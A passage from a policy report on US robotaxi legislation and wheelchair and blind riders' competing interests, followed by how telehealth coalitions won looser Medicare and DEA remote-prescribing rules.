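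The ban is modest but has come up repeatedly in Congress. It was in the 2017 Senate bill, and a House member proposed it again in the 2021-22 Congress, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117-8*. Stanton's first version of the AV Accessibility Act, introduced in January 2024, got no further than referral to a subcommittee, according to LegiScan's *AV Accessibility Act* (2024). The July 2025 version was still in subcommittee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AV Accessibility Act* (2025).

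Stanton's case for the ban was broader than the text. Rep. Stanton's office (2024) argued in a summary of the 2024 bill that the ban was necessary to make disabled Americans certain that they could use self-driving ride services "with confidence". But a robotaxi passenger does not need a licence unless a state starts to demand one. The rest of the 2025 bill authorises $5 million for a study of kerbs, pavements and pick-up zones, but a wheelchair user who can cross the pavement more easily might still be unable to get into the car.

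H.R. 4419 also has a legal weakness. It protects a "qualified individual with a disability", a term from the Americans with Disabilities Act for someone who meets the essential requirements of a programme, and a state might argue that eyesight is an essential requirement for any driving licence. The Consortium's wording leaves out "qualified", which gives states less room for that argument.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

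On 21 May 2026 the full House Energy and Commerce Committee approved H.R. 7389 by 48 votes to 1, according to the committee's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026). It did not advance H.R. 7390 that day.

The committee had first removed a contentious section on exemptions from H.R. 7389. As Guthrie introduced it, the bill would have raised the limit on exemptions from 2,500 vehicles to 90,000, let them last up to five years, and counted them as approved if regulators did not decide on a complete application within a year. The rewritten bill kept the wheelchair study almost unchanged, probably because nobody had much reason to oppose it.

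The House transportation committee meanwhile approved a highway bill, H.R. 8870, by 62 votes to 2. It would create federal rules for self-driving trucks and buses and require another study, on the accessibility of autonomous vehicles. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes this committee vote, although its title refers to House passage. The bill's truck provisions are stricter than H.R. 7390 in one important respect, because a manufacturer would have to show that its vehicle performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. H.R. 7390 requires only a conclusion that the risk is not unreasonable.

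Peters and colleagues at the law firm Holland & Knight reported in June that the Energy and Commerce Committee had not reached bipartisan agreement on H.R. 7390. The committee's leaders still hoped to include the bill in the final highway package. Senate staff were reportedly writing their own bill to cover both cars and trucks.

In July Sam Graves, the chairman of the House transportation committee, said that package would not reach the floor until after the August recess, although the existing law was due to expire on 30 September (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*). Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, expected Congress to develop a long-term bill in 2027, after the November elections, with many new members on the committee. His organisation, Transportation for America, wants them to discard the 2026 text and start again.

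H.R. 7390 appears to have got no further than its one-vote win in February, and some of its deadlines have passed, including the 30 September 2026 deadline for the Transportation Department to finish the crash database rule. Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

A separate bill to ban internet-connected Chinese cars was still moving. Its Senate co-sponsor, Bernie Moreno, said it was on track for a vote in the second week of December, according to Claims Journal's *Bill to Ban Chinese Cars Headed for Vote Next Week, Moreno Says* (2026). The May version of H.R. 7389 also has a part on foreign adversaries in the car industry. If Congress passes the popular measures separately, the wheelchair study will have to wait for another bill.

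Companies can get some of what they want without Congress. In June the Transportation Department proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). A month later the administration was also working on safety requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). In September the administration published a national strategy in which it promised to put safety first and cut red tape (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*).

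This weakens the disability groups' bargaining position. Their endorsement is worth most to companies that need votes in Congress, and a company that can sell a car without pedals under a new regulation needs those votes less. But the companies would still want Congress to override state laws. If the sponsors try again in 2027, the groups could make their support for preemption conditional on two changes that cost little, the licence ban and an explicit exception for civil rights and accessibility laws. The wheelchair rule would be harder to win because the companies would have to pay for it.

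## Why do disabled people disagree about robotaxis?

Disabled people disagree about robotaxis mostly because blind people can ride in the ones now on the road, while people who stay in a power wheelchair cannot. If a city lets the companies in without conditions, a blind resident may gain a new way to travel, but a wheelchair user gains nothing and may lose the best chance to get the city to require wheelchair-accessible service. Both groups made their case to the D.C. Council in 2026, and wheelchair users have raised similar objections in Nevada and California.

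### Who can use the cars

*Navigating Toward AI* (Heydarian, Whistler and Silverman, 2026), written for the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), reports a survey of 1,735 American adults, 1,070 of whom had a disability or a chronic health condition. The survey ran between July and October 2025. Among blind and low-vision respondents, 47 per cent said it was extremely important for companies to develop self-driving cars, compared with 12 per cent of sighted respondents. No other disability group differed markedly from people without disabilities.

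People who don't drive were generally more enthusiastic, and 83 per cent of the blind and low-vision respondents didn't drive. That can't be the whole explanation, because 43 per cent of respondents with physical disabilities didn't drive either, and their enthusiasm was close to average. They may have expected less from the cars. Only 9 of the 159 respondents with physical disabilities (6 per cent) had ever ridden in one, compared with 11 per cent of people without disabilities. Heydarian and colleagues think this is because many of them could not get in. The design of the vehicles is better evidence of that problem, since nine is a small number and the group includes people who can walk. Current models generally have no ramp and no way for a passenger to fasten a wheelchair without help.

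A ramp would solve only part of the problem, because a city that wants accessible robotaxis also has to think about where they stop. One respondent who uses a power wheelchair had tried a demonstration vehicle with a ramp and said the ramp was safe only if the car stopped beside a kerb, because the slope down to street level would be too steep.

Blind riders had complaints too. Of the 35 blind and low-vision people who had tried a self-driving car, 49 per cent said the experience was fully accessible, compared with 75 per cent of sighted riders. Blind and low-vision riders had trouble finding the car, missed sound cues and were not always dropped off somewhere safe. One reported being dropped "nowhere near my actual destination more times than I can count". A human driver can correct a mistake like that when the passenger speaks up.

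The 49 per cent comes from about 17 people, so even in a random sample the true figure could easily be a third or two thirds. It also combines brands. Of all the riders in the survey, 56 per cent had used Waymo and 41 per cent a self-driving Tesla, which may in some cases have been a private car with someone at the wheel. The figure is therefore a poor guide to any one company's service, but it suggests that some of blind people's enthusiasm is for a product that companies have not yet finished.

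Price also limits the benefit. Only 36 per cent of the riders said they could afford to take a self-driving car whenever they needed one, and 22 per cent of disabled riders could not afford another trip. Affordability is probably worse nationally, because 72 per cent of the sample had at least a bachelor's degree and 79 per cent had worked in the past two years.

In the survey, 98 per cent of respondents said that good public transport was important, and 47 per cent said the same of developing self-driving cars. Respondents rated the two separately, so the figures don't show how much bus service a blind person would give up for a robotaxi. But they suggest that few disabled people see robotaxis as a replacement for buses and trains.

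The sample is not nationally representative. Blind and low-vision people made up 21 per cent of it, far above their share of the population, and 63 per cent of respondents were women. AFB takes part in We Will Ride, which robotaxi companies help to fund, but the Ford Foundation paid for this work and the results are not favourable to the industry. The survey asked about the technology rather than any law, so it does not show how many blind people would accept a robotaxi bill that left wheelchair users out.

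### Drivers who refuse guide dogs

Blind people's interest in driverless cars owes much to their experience with human drivers. Guide Dogs for the Blind, a training school, surveyed 185 guide dog users in the United States and Canada in January and February 2023. More than 83 per cent said that a ride-hailing driver had refused them, many of them several times. The school's *GDB Rideshare Survey Report* also cites research in which drivers admitted to taking longer routes with these passengers to raise the fare.

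Another school, The Seeing Eye, surveyed more than 500 guide dog handlers in October and November 2023, according to Pet Insight (2024). Its *Access Barriers Report* (2024) covers both refusals and unequal treatment by ride-hailing drivers.

People whom drivers have turned away are more likely to answer these surveys, and asking whether a driver has ever refused them doesn't measure how often it happens. But the surveys are not the only evidence, because the Justice Department has sued both Uber and Lyft over such refusals.

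The National Federation of the Blind's agreements with Uber and Lyft did not end the refusals, according to its magazine, Braille Monitor (2024). In October 2024, more than 200 people protested outside the two companies' San Francisco offices.

The American Foundation for the Blind's *July 2026 Written Testimony on DC Autonomous Vehicle Law* (2026) reports that some guide dog users now think they will not get another dog when their current one retires. Only a minority of blind adults use guide dogs, so this affects fewer people than the survey's 47 per cent might suggest. Those it does affect have had a legal right to ride with their dogs for decades but have not been able to rely on it. Robotaxis appeal to them because there is no driver to break the law, so they no longer need anyone to enforce it.

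### The Washington, D.C. bill

Washington, D.C., allows companies to test self-driving cars only with a test operator on board. In May 2026 Charles Allen, who chairs the D.C. Council's transportation committee, introduced the *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026*, which would let companies carry paying passengers as early as January 2028. The bill was more permissive than the existing law, but its terms were strict. Each company could run up to 200 cars until the city approved a plan for expansion. Companies would pay $1 million to apply, $5 million for a permit and 15 cents for every mile their cars drove.

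The bill required a website or app through which disabled passengers could request and receive rides. It also barred companies from making customers accept arbitration, a ban disability groups had sought from Congress without success. It did not require any vehicle that a person could enter in a wheelchair. Robotaxi services would have had to follow the city's existing laws on taxis and ride-hailing. A lawyer might have argued that this extended the taxi industry's wheelchair quota to robotaxis, but neither the city's regulator nor disabled witnesses counted on it.

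The committee's July hearing lasted ten hours and drew more than 80 witnesses. Claire Stanley and Scott Thornhill, who work for the American Council of the Blind, spoke for the bill, as they discuss in ACB Media's *AVs in DC* (2026). Their organisation belongs to Waymo's accessibility network, but it also signed the letters asking Congress to require wheelchair access. Stanley's reasons included her guide dog and the city's slow paratransit, a shared door-to-door service for disabled people that passengers must book at least a day ahead. On paratransit, which she described in NOTUS's *D.C.'s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?*, a trip that should take 20 minutes can take an hour.

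Kelly Mack, who uses a wheelchair, depends on the same paratransit service. She and her husband once had to go to the airport a day before an early flight because the service could not guarantee an accessible vehicle in time. Most of the accessible Uber and Lyft rides she orders are canceled. She asked the council to require Waymo to serve wheelchair users, because otherwise they would have to sue to get service.

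Mack and Stanley described much the same failure. Heidi Case, another wheelchair user, told NOTUS that she and her allies supported the wider disability community in getting what it needed, and that they wanted to extend the companies' obligations. They objected to the bill because it imposed no duty on the companies, and adding one would have resolved their objection.

### The Uber and Lyft precedent

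Wheelchair users in Washington had a particular reason to distrust promises. When the city let Uber and Lyft operate more than a decade ago, it did not require them to offer accessible rides. Jonathan Rogers, who directs the city's Department of For-Hire Vehicles, called this a "big flaw" and urged the council to require accessible rides from robotaxi companies.

Taxi companies have 5 per cent of the market and must make a fifth of their fleets accessible, while Uber and Lyft have 95 per cent and no such requirement, according to the Department of For-Hire Vehicles' *2026 Performance Oversight Pre-hearing Questions* (2026). One of the ride-hailing companies offers no accessible rides and refers wheelchair users to taxis. Rogers told NOTUS that taxis provide about 96 per cent of the city's wheelchair-accessible rides and completed more than 166,000 of them in 2025.

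Those two numbers do not match his department's own written answers. The department reported 15,360 accessible ride-hailing trips in the 2024 fiscal year. For 2025 it reported 12,111 ordinary taxi trips and 10,875 through Transport DC, the city's subsidised ride programme. That means taxis provided about 23,000 trips rather than 166,000, or about 60 per cent of the rides. Jonathan Rogers (2026) testified in April, in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Oversight Hearing*, that Transport DC had provided 5,545 wheelchair trips so far that year, which fits the smaller total. The larger total may count every trip by an accessible taxi, whoever the passenger was, but neither source explains the difference.

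Even on the lower figures, ride-hailing companies provided one wheelchair trip for about every 3,200 other trips, while taxis, excluding Transport DC, provided one for about every 220.

The taxi quota hasn't worked especially well, either. The department told the council that a fleet requirement does not guarantee anyone a timely ride, and proposed replacing it with a maximum wait of 20 minutes and a rule that companies must complete 90 per cent of accessible requests. Drivers are in short supply as well as vehicles. In 2025 the city paid drivers of accessible taxis an extra $10 a trip and $25 an hour in the evenings, with a $1,000 bonus for recruits. One company recruited four drivers, one of whom consistently met the trip requirement, and the other company recruited none. The department spent about $149,000 of the programme's $500,000 budget.

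This gives wheelchair users a reason to want robotaxis, because a self-driving accessible car would not depend on recruiting drivers who would rather drive a saloon.

### Does a suitable vehicle exist?

Waymo told the council that it could not put a wheelchair-accessible car on the road. Matthew Walsh, a company spokesperson, testified that Waymo does not build vehicles and had not found an electric model that was fully wheelchair-accessible and could also carry its equipment.

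Electric cars carry large batteries under the floor, where they get in the way of a ramp, as Streetsblog explains. But companies can commission vehicles designed to be accessible. Amazon's Zoox designed its robotaxi from scratch, and it still cannot carry a wheelchair. Cruise had a design for an accessible robotaxi, which General Motors dropped when it stopped funding the business. A Tesla spokesperson told the council that Tesla was trying to develop one. No wheelchair-accessible robotaxi exists, mainly because the companies that could have ordered one have had other priorities and no law has made them change course.

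Jonathan Rogers gave the simpler reply that Washington's taxi companies don't build cars either. They don't employ their drivers directly or own most of their vehicles, yet the city requires a fifth of their fleets to be accessible. He found it "a little ironic" that small local businesses had to meet a standard that multinational companies said they couldn't. The comparison is inexact because a taxi company can buy a converted minivan, while Waymo can't yet buy one that drives itself. But Rogers's point is a good answer to the claim that a company that doesn't build cars can't be responsible for access.

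Waymo could also hire converted minivans with human drivers, as it already does in some cities. It told NOTUS that it was working out how to provide accessible vehicles alongside its driverless fleet if Washington allowed it to operate there.

AFB, an organisation for blind people, urged the council both to encourage robotaxis and to require access for all disabled people, starting with a growing number of accessible vehicles and leading to accessible robotaxis. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours robotaxis, also argued for both in its *Testimony on Washington DC's Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act*. It said that the cars would not refuse guide dogs and that the city should compel operators to provide wheelchair-accessible vehicles as fleets grew.

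### The November revision and the vote

Allen's revised bill, dated 9 November, would have required companies to add wheelchair-accessible robotaxis. Greg Rogers (2026), who writes for the Innovation Majority Institute, compared the two versions of the bill in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*. Companies would have had to start adding accessible cars by January 2032, or 18 months after the city certified that one had entered commercial service elsewhere in the country, whichever came first. By 2034, a fifth of each fleet would have had to be accessible. The bill allowed 200 cars per company and 800 across the city, so full fleets would have included 40 accessible cars per company and 160 in all.

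The 18-month trigger was clever because once one company put the vehicle on the road, its competitors could no longer argue that it did not exist. It also gave every company a small reason to hope that nobody would go first, but the fixed date limited what they could gain by waiting.

Paid service was unlikely to begin before 2028, and wheelchair users would still have waited up to four years after that. Two other provisions would have helped in the meantime. One would have required the regulator to eliminate the difference in waiting times between wheelchair users and everyone else across all taxis and ride-hailing. The other would have put a share of the robotaxi fees left after the city's own costs toward transport for disabled people, a quarter for three years and then half.

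The committee voted the bill down on 12 November (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). The reported objections concerned jobs and public safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*). So the bill failed even though its text had largely settled disabled people's disagreement.

Another bill, Councilmember Brianne Nadeau's For-Hire Passenger Service Reform Act, is still pending after passing its first vote, and AAPD expects the final vote on 15 December. Besides penalizing late and missed accessible rides, it would forbid drivers and companies to refuse passengers with wheelchairs or service animals, charge them extra or require them to bring an attendant. The bill would therefore address both Stanley's and Mack's complaints.

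Nadeau's bill could also matter for robotaxis. Allen's original bill would have made robotaxi services obey the city's taxi and ride-hailing laws, apart from rules that make sense only for a human driver. If the council passes Nadeau's bill and a later robotaxi bill keeps that clause, the companies would have duties on accessible rides from the start.

### Nevada and California

In August 2026 the Nevada Transportation Authority let Waymo run up to 1,000 driverless cars in the Las Vegas area. It approved 1,000 more for Aviari, an Uber subsidiary, and 5,000 for Tesla. Kelsey Brickl, a disability rights advocate from New York who was planning a trip to Las Vegas, asked the authority to reconsider Waymo's approval until the company showed how it would serve people like her.

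Brickl's power wheelchair weighs 388 pounds and does not fold. *As Waymo expands fleet, some wheelchair users will be left at curb* (Girnus, 2026) reports that one firm quoted her $373 each way between the airport and the Strip, and that another could not carry a chair over 300 pounds. She booked a more expensive hotel suite so she could add a $1,000 arrival package that included the transfer.

The authority replied that someone who was not a party to the case could not challenge its decision there and would have to go to court. Streetsblog disputes this, saying that state law allows petitions within 15 days, a deadline Brickl met. She said she could not realistically bring an emergency lawsuit in another state.

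The text of the rule may matter more than the procedure. Streetsblog describes Nevada law as requiring companies to provide accessible vehicles on request, but the wording Girnus quotes only requires a company that cannot provide one to direct the passenger to an accessible alternative, "if available". Brickl's search suggests that this may help little in Las Vegas, where a company could comply by referring her to the firms that had already turned her down or quoted $373. The authority said it would check the point before issuing the final permit. Waymo said it would follow the rules and was looking at how to do more than they required.

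Brickl owns shares in Waymo's parent company and doesn't object to driverless cars themselves, but she worries that they will take business from the few services that can carry her. Her fear is reasonable but hard to test. Robotaxis probably compete most directly with Uber and Lyft, which carry few wheelchair users, but accessible taxis usually belong to small firms that may not survive losing even a little of their ordinary business.

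Californians had the same argument three years earlier. On 10 August 2023, the state's Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. In a day of public testimony before the vote, blind people and others who could not drive supported the permits, while wheelchair users objected that they could not get into the cars. City officials also opposed the permits, mainly because stalled cars had blocked fire engines.

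The blind witnesses got what they asked for from Waymo but not from Cruise, whose permits the state suspended that October after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Wheelchair users in San Francisco can also book through Waymo, but they get a separate van with a human driver, according to Wheelchair Travel's *Autonomous Taxis Won't Be Accessible With Laws Like These*. Three years later, that is better than nothing but far short of the independence the companies advertise.

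### How a state can stop a city from requiring access

Washington, D.C., could debate a wheelchair quota because it has no state government above it, although Congress can overrule its laws. In most other cities, the state legislature can preempt local rules. If it does, and the state's own law does not mention wheelchairs, robotaxi operators have no duty to carry them beyond what federal law requires, and the city cannot add one.

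Many states did this for Uber and Lyft. Florida's 2017 law puts ride-hailing companies exclusively under state law, and Ohio passed a similar one in 2015. Neither law mentions wheelchair access, and Wheelchair Travel, a site for disabled travellers, reports that neither state has an accessible Uber or Lyft service.

Georgia has two such laws. One gives the state sole control over ride-hailing and taxi regulation, and the other forbids rules that limit the authority to operate fully autonomous vehicles. When Waymo came to Atlanta, it offered wheelchair users no alternative, although it was already sending them vans in San Francisco. The most obvious difference between the two cities is what regulators could require of the company.

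Missouri's H.B. 2069, in the version the state House passed by 96 votes to 48, would go further and bar cities and state agencies from imposing "taxes, fees, or other requirements, including performance standards" on driverless cars. Applied to Washington, the same ban would block the city's proposed fleet quota, mileage fee and fund for disabled passengers.

There are sensible reasons for statewide rules. A robotaxi that crosses six suburbs can't easily obey six sets of equipment standards, and a small town could use an access rule as a pretext for keeping the cars out. But a legislature can set statewide rules and still require accessible service itself, or it can set the driving rules and let cities keep the power to require accessible service.

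Wheelchair Travel probably overstates the effect of preemption when it blames it for most of the missing service. Washington was free to regulate Uber and Lyft but did not for more than ten years, and many cities never used the power that preemption takes away. Preemption does the most harm where a city has finally decided to act, and the preemption clause in the SELF DRIVE Act could create a similar problem nationally.

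### Unions and the public interest

Opponents of robotaxis also build coalitions and appeal to the public interest. Groups tied to the Teamsters union and to the AFL-CIO, the main American labour federation, helped to block bills that would have benefited robotaxi companies in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026). By May, legislation had stalled in at least eight states, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland. The unions cited road safety and local control as well as jobs.

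Fischer and Reinstein (2026) reported in *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* that unions, ride-hailing drivers and some advocacy groups opposed Allen's bill in Washington, citing safety and the livelihoods of about 35,000 gig workers. Both are lawyers at Holland & Knight, which lobbies for Waymo in the city. Axios reported in *Scoop* that Waymo was paying $10,000 a month each to that firm's lobbyist and to a firm founded by a former council member, and had encouraged supporters to write to city hall.

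In Yandle's terms, the drivers' unions have the commercial interest and road safety is their moral argument. That does not make the argument false. Allen, who supported robotaxis, acknowledged in his letter introducing the bill that they had stalled in a power cut and illegally passed a stopped school bus. A union's interest in its members' jobs is also well known, so lawmakers can allow for it more easily than for a sponsorship they have never heard of.

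A wheelchair user wants a strict access amendment because she hopes robotaxi companies will meet its requirements, while a union that wants no robotaxis at all may support the same amendment because it hopes they can't. Lawmakers can tell the two apart by asking what each would do if the companies agreed to the requirements. Mack and Case would presumably have supported Allen's bill. The November version also offered labour a major gain, the right for ride-hailing drivers to organise, but concerns about jobs still helped to defeat it.

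Supporting drivers who could lose their jobs is more awkward for blind passengers, because some of those drivers have refused them rides. Many other drivers have never refused a passenger, and wheelchair users rely on drivers to fasten their chairs.

### What delay costs, and what unconditional entry costs

If a city delays its robotaxi law for two years to win a wheelchair-access requirement, its blind residents lose two years of rides that no driver could refuse. An estimated 17,000 people in Washington have a vision disability, but far fewer would have used the service often, given the fares, the fleets of 200 cars per company, and the many blind people who get around well enough by train. The loss is still serious for someone who misses medical appointments because drivers refuse to take her guide dog.

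The two-year delay may also last longer, and people who ask for a delay to improve a bill can't promise that it will be short. According to Axios, Washington's transport department had until the autumn of 2022 to report on how to accommodate self-driving cars safely, and it had still not finished in early 2026.

If a city lets robotaxi companies in without requiring accessible service, the harm to wheelchair users comes after the companies are established. Supporters of quick entry say it does them no harm, because they can still travel as they did before. But once the companies have customers, the council has little left to offer in exchange for access, and Washington's experience with Uber and Lyft suggests that a correction can take more than ten years. If the state has preempted local rules, the city can't correct the mistake at all. Accessible taxis may meanwhile lose the customers they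 need to stay in business, though the evidence for that is thin.

A city seldom has to choose between these losses. It can require accessible vans with human drivers from the first day, then set a date for accessible robotaxis. Waymo already provides such vans in San Francisco and has kept operating there. A city would have to choose if it allowed no robotaxis until they could carry wheelchairs, because blind people would then be waiting for a vehicle that nobody sells.

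Rides in the vans can cost more and take longer to arrive, as Brickl has complained, and Washington's pilot showed how hard it is to find drivers. A limit on waiting times, with a penalty for missing it, would at least make the company responsible for finding them. A small city has less bargaining power than Washington, and a company that finds its terms too expensive can skip it. Blind residents would then go without robotaxis because of a condition that helped nobody. Such a city might do better to charge a modest fee per trip and spend the money on accessible rides.

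Allen's November bill combined a deadline, a waiting-time requirement and a fund. It failed, so it is unknown whether the companies would have accepted or met the deadline.

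## How did telehealth companies and patient groups win looser rules?

Telehealth has divided patients far less than robotaxis have divided disabled people, because most patients can use a telephone or a video call. This made it easier to hold a broad alliance together. Since 2020, companies, hospitals, clinicians and patient groups have worked to keep two sets of American rules loose. One covers when the federal insurance programme Medicare pays for remote care, and the other covers when clinicians may prescribe controlled drugs to patients they have never met in person.

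### The rules before 2020

Medicare's permanent rules restrict telehealth mainly by location. The Alliance for Connected Care, a coalition that has lobbied for more than a decade to change them, explains that Medicare generally covers only certain sites and rural areas. A patient's home usually does not count. The rules also exclude some professions, such as physical, occupational and speech therapists, and require patients who get remote mental health care to make occasional in-person visits. These rules govern payment, so a doctor in Chicago could legally hold a video visit with a patient at home in 2019, but Medicare usually would not have paid for it.

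The Ryan Haight Online Pharmacy Consumer Protection Act of 2008 goes further and makes some remote prescribing illegal. Congress named it after an 18-year-old who died of an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller. A doctor who had never examined him prescribed the drug, and an online pharmacy supplied it. The act covers only controlled substances, which include opioids, stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), many sedatives and buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. Clinicians must generally examine a patient in person before prescribing these drugs online.

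The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) enforces the act. According to its *Fourth Temporary Extension of COVID-19 Telemedicine Flexibilities for Prescription of Controlled Medications* (2025), a clinician who has examined a patient once may prescribe remotely to that patient indefinitely, even if the visit concerned a different problem. The act also allows seven exceptions, including one for clinicians who hold a "special registration" from the DEA. For years no clinician could get one because the DEA had not created it. In 2018 Congress gave the agency a year to write the rules, and the Alliance for Connected Care (2026) pointed out in a briefing that the agency missed the deadline.

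In March 2020, Congress passed emergency laws that loosened Medicare's limits. That same month, the DEA told clinicians in two letters that they could prescribe controlled drugs by video without an examination, and buprenorphine by telephone.

### Who belongs, who pays and who speaks

Companies and politicians started the Alliance for Connected Care in December 2013, long before the pandemic. Its leaders included the former Senate majority leaders Tom Daschle, a Democrat, and Trent Lott, a Republican, and the former senator John Breaux. According to Pogorelc's *Verizon, WellPoint, CVS, Walgreens Ally with Former Senators*, the board included Verizon, WellPoint, CVS, Walgreens, HealthSpot and Teladoc, which sells video consultations. Every member that Pogorelc named was a company.

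Patient groups joined later, some of them first as advisers. The 13 new members announced by the Alliance for Connected Care (2024) included the American Heart Association and the PAN Foundation, a patient charity, alongside clinicians' associations and a trade body for mental health insurers. The Alliance's director, Chris Adamec, said the members all wanted virtual care to be "simple to access and simple to bill". Its senior vice president, who leads its policy strategy, previously ran government affairs at the online clinic Hims & Hers, according to the Alliance for Connected Care's *Leadership & Advocacy Team*.

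The other main lobby is ATA Action, the advocacy arm of the American Telemedicine Association (ATA). Wicklund (2022) reported in *ATA Recruits Patient Advocates to Help Lobby for Telehealth Expansion* that ATA Action launched the Patient Voices for Telehealth Coalition in September 2022 with 14 founding members, including the ALS Association, the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation and the Michael J. Fox Foundation. Members attend regular policy meetings with ATA Action's own members and staff. ATA Action announced the coalition under its own name, so it is not a front group. But ATA Action opened it to groups whose constituents "have a vested interest in ensuring access to telehealth services", so it was likely to attract organisations that already agreed, and a group worried about careless online prescribing would have had little reason to apply.

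Both lobbies are 501(c)(6) organisations, the tax category for trade associations, and do not have to publish what each member gives. Large companies probably provide most of the funding, because trade associations usually charge larger members higher fees, but outsiders cannot check this.

Patient groups do not always speak at coalition events. In July 2026 the Alliance for Connected Care held an event on Capitol Hill to deliver a pledge, signed by more than 200 organisations and clinicians, to campaign for permanent Medicare coverage of telehealth. The Alliance's *Coalition of More Than 200 Health Care Organizations Delivers Telehealth Voters Pledge* (2026) names seven speakers besides members of Congress. They came from the Alliance, two hospital systems, associations of nurse practitioners, social workers and rural clinics, and a council of health care executives. None came from a patient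 organisation. The patients' case appears further down, among the quotations from signatories. A retired librarian in Kentucky with type 1 diabetes, who has no car and uses a wheeled walker, called the benefit "a godsend". A Parkinson's group wrote that Wyoming has no movement disorder specialists.

Lobbies like these can take up new issues after their first members join. The Alliance for Connected Care recently urged the FDA not to regulate medical software more strictly just because it uses generative AI, according to its *Our Members*. Some of the patient groups that joined to protect video visits may have no view on that.

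### The deadlines

Congress sets the Medicare deadlines, and the DEA, acting with the health department, has set those for prescribing.

| Deadline | Rules due to expire | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November 2023 | Prescribing | DEA extended them to the end of 2024 |
| 31 December 2024 | Both | Congress extended Medicare's to 31 March 2025, and DEA extended prescribing to the end of 2025 |
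| 31 March 2025 | Medicare | Congress extended them to 30 September 2025 |
| 30 September 2025 | Medicare | They lapsed for about six weeks, then Congress extended them to 30 January 2026 |
| 31 December 2025 | Prescribing | DEA extended them for a year |
| 30 January 2026 | Medicare | They lapsed for a few days, then Congress extended them to 31 December 2027 |
| 31 December 2026 | Prescribing | A permanent rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a transition to 15 August |

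Both Medicare lapses came from disputes over government funding, because Congress had put the telehealth extensions into spending laws. In August 2025 ATA Action (2025) co-led a letter from more than 350 organisations that asked Congress to make the Medicare rules permanent or extend them for as long as possible. Congress did neither before the government shut down on 1 October. The law that ended the shutdown on 12 November restored the rules for less than three months, according to K&L Gates' *Climbing Back Up the Telehealth Cliff*.

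On 4 November, in the middle of the lapse, more than 450 organisations wrote to congressional leaders, according to ATA's *Stakeholder Letter Urging Congress for a Long-term Telehealth Fix* (2025). They asked Congress to restore coverage and to pay clinicians who had kept seeing patients in the meantime. The signatories included AARP (the large membership organisation for older Americans), the Alzheimer's Impact Movement, Teladoc, Amazon, Microsoft, many hospital systems, dozens of rare disease groups and therapists with small private practices.

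In January 2026 the Alliance for Connected Care (2026) wrote again in its own name and attached the November letter with all its signatures. AARP had signed the November letter, which asked for a long-term fix to Medicare coverage. It did not sign the January letter, in which the Alliance also told Congress to stop letting cost estimates hold up a permanent law. Attaching an old sign-on letter is common, and the Alliance did so openly, but a hurried reader could still credit AARP with the argument about cost estimates.

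The rules lapsed again at the end of January, during a four-day partial shutdown, and President Trump signed the new extension on 3 February. According to the American College of Physicians guide *Expiration of Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities*, Medicare then treated the rules as if they had never lapsed. Baker Donelson's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended for Several More Years* notes that the same law extended a programme for hospital-level care at home to September 2030. Congress was therefore willing to extend a related benefit beyond 2027.

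### The new prescribing rule

The DEA first tried to replace the emergency prescribing rules in March 2023. Its two proposals drew 38,369 comments, and it responded by extending the emergency rules.

In January 2025 the DEA proposed the special registration that Congress had asked for. To prescribe Schedule II drugs, which include ADHD stimulants and many opioid painkillers, clinicians would have had to be in the same state as the patient and write fewer than half of their Schedule II prescriptions through telehealth. A psychiatrist who saw patients only by video could not have met that limit. Some companies that connect patients with prescribers online would also have had to register. The Alliance for Connected Care urged the incoming Trump administration to withdraw the proposal, and HealthLeaders reported that the ATA also strongly opposed it.

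The DEA published its final rule, *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), on 2 December 2026, after receiving 6,475 comments. The rule creates two registrations for clinicians who prescribe to patients they have not examined. The basic one covers Schedules III to V, which include buprenorphine and common sedatives. The advanced one adds Schedule II, but only for seven specialties. *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026) lists these as psychiatry, hospice, palliative care, long-term care, paediatrics, neurology and oncology. Clinicians also need a DEA registration for each state where they treat patients this way, at $55 every three years, or up to $2,750 for all 50 states.

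The DEA dropped the same-state rule, the 50 per cent limit and the registration of online companies. ATA Action (2026) counted all three among its "key wins" and said its advocacy had made a difference. The American Psychiatric Association had also objected to the limit, warning of "significant disruptions in patient care", according to Psychiatric News' *New Rule Allows Controlled Substance Prescribing Via Telehealth—Permanently* (2026).

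Patients had a direct interest in two of those changes. Someone in Wyoming whose only psychiatrist works by video from Colorado would have lost stimulant prescriptions under the same-state rule, and perhaps under the limit too. Patients' interest in the third is less obvious, because a company can register with the DEA and keep serving the same people. Registration might have driven away small companies or delayed new ones, but it would mainly have made the companies, not only the clinicians who work through them, answerable to the agency.

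The rule is looser than the DEA's pre-pandemic application of the 2008 act but stricter than the emergency rules, which let any DEA-registered clinician prescribe Schedule II drugs by video. Most family doctors will lose that ability for patients they have never examined in person, and ATA Action has objected. Its objection is strongest for rural areas, where patients may have no psychiatrist nearby and rely on primary care.

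### The fear of a sudden cutoff

Unlike robotaxi supporters, who have to describe people who might one day benefit, telehealth advocates could point to patients who already had appointments and prescriptions, and to the date they would lose them. They called this the "telemedicine cliff", and the DEA adopted the phrase.

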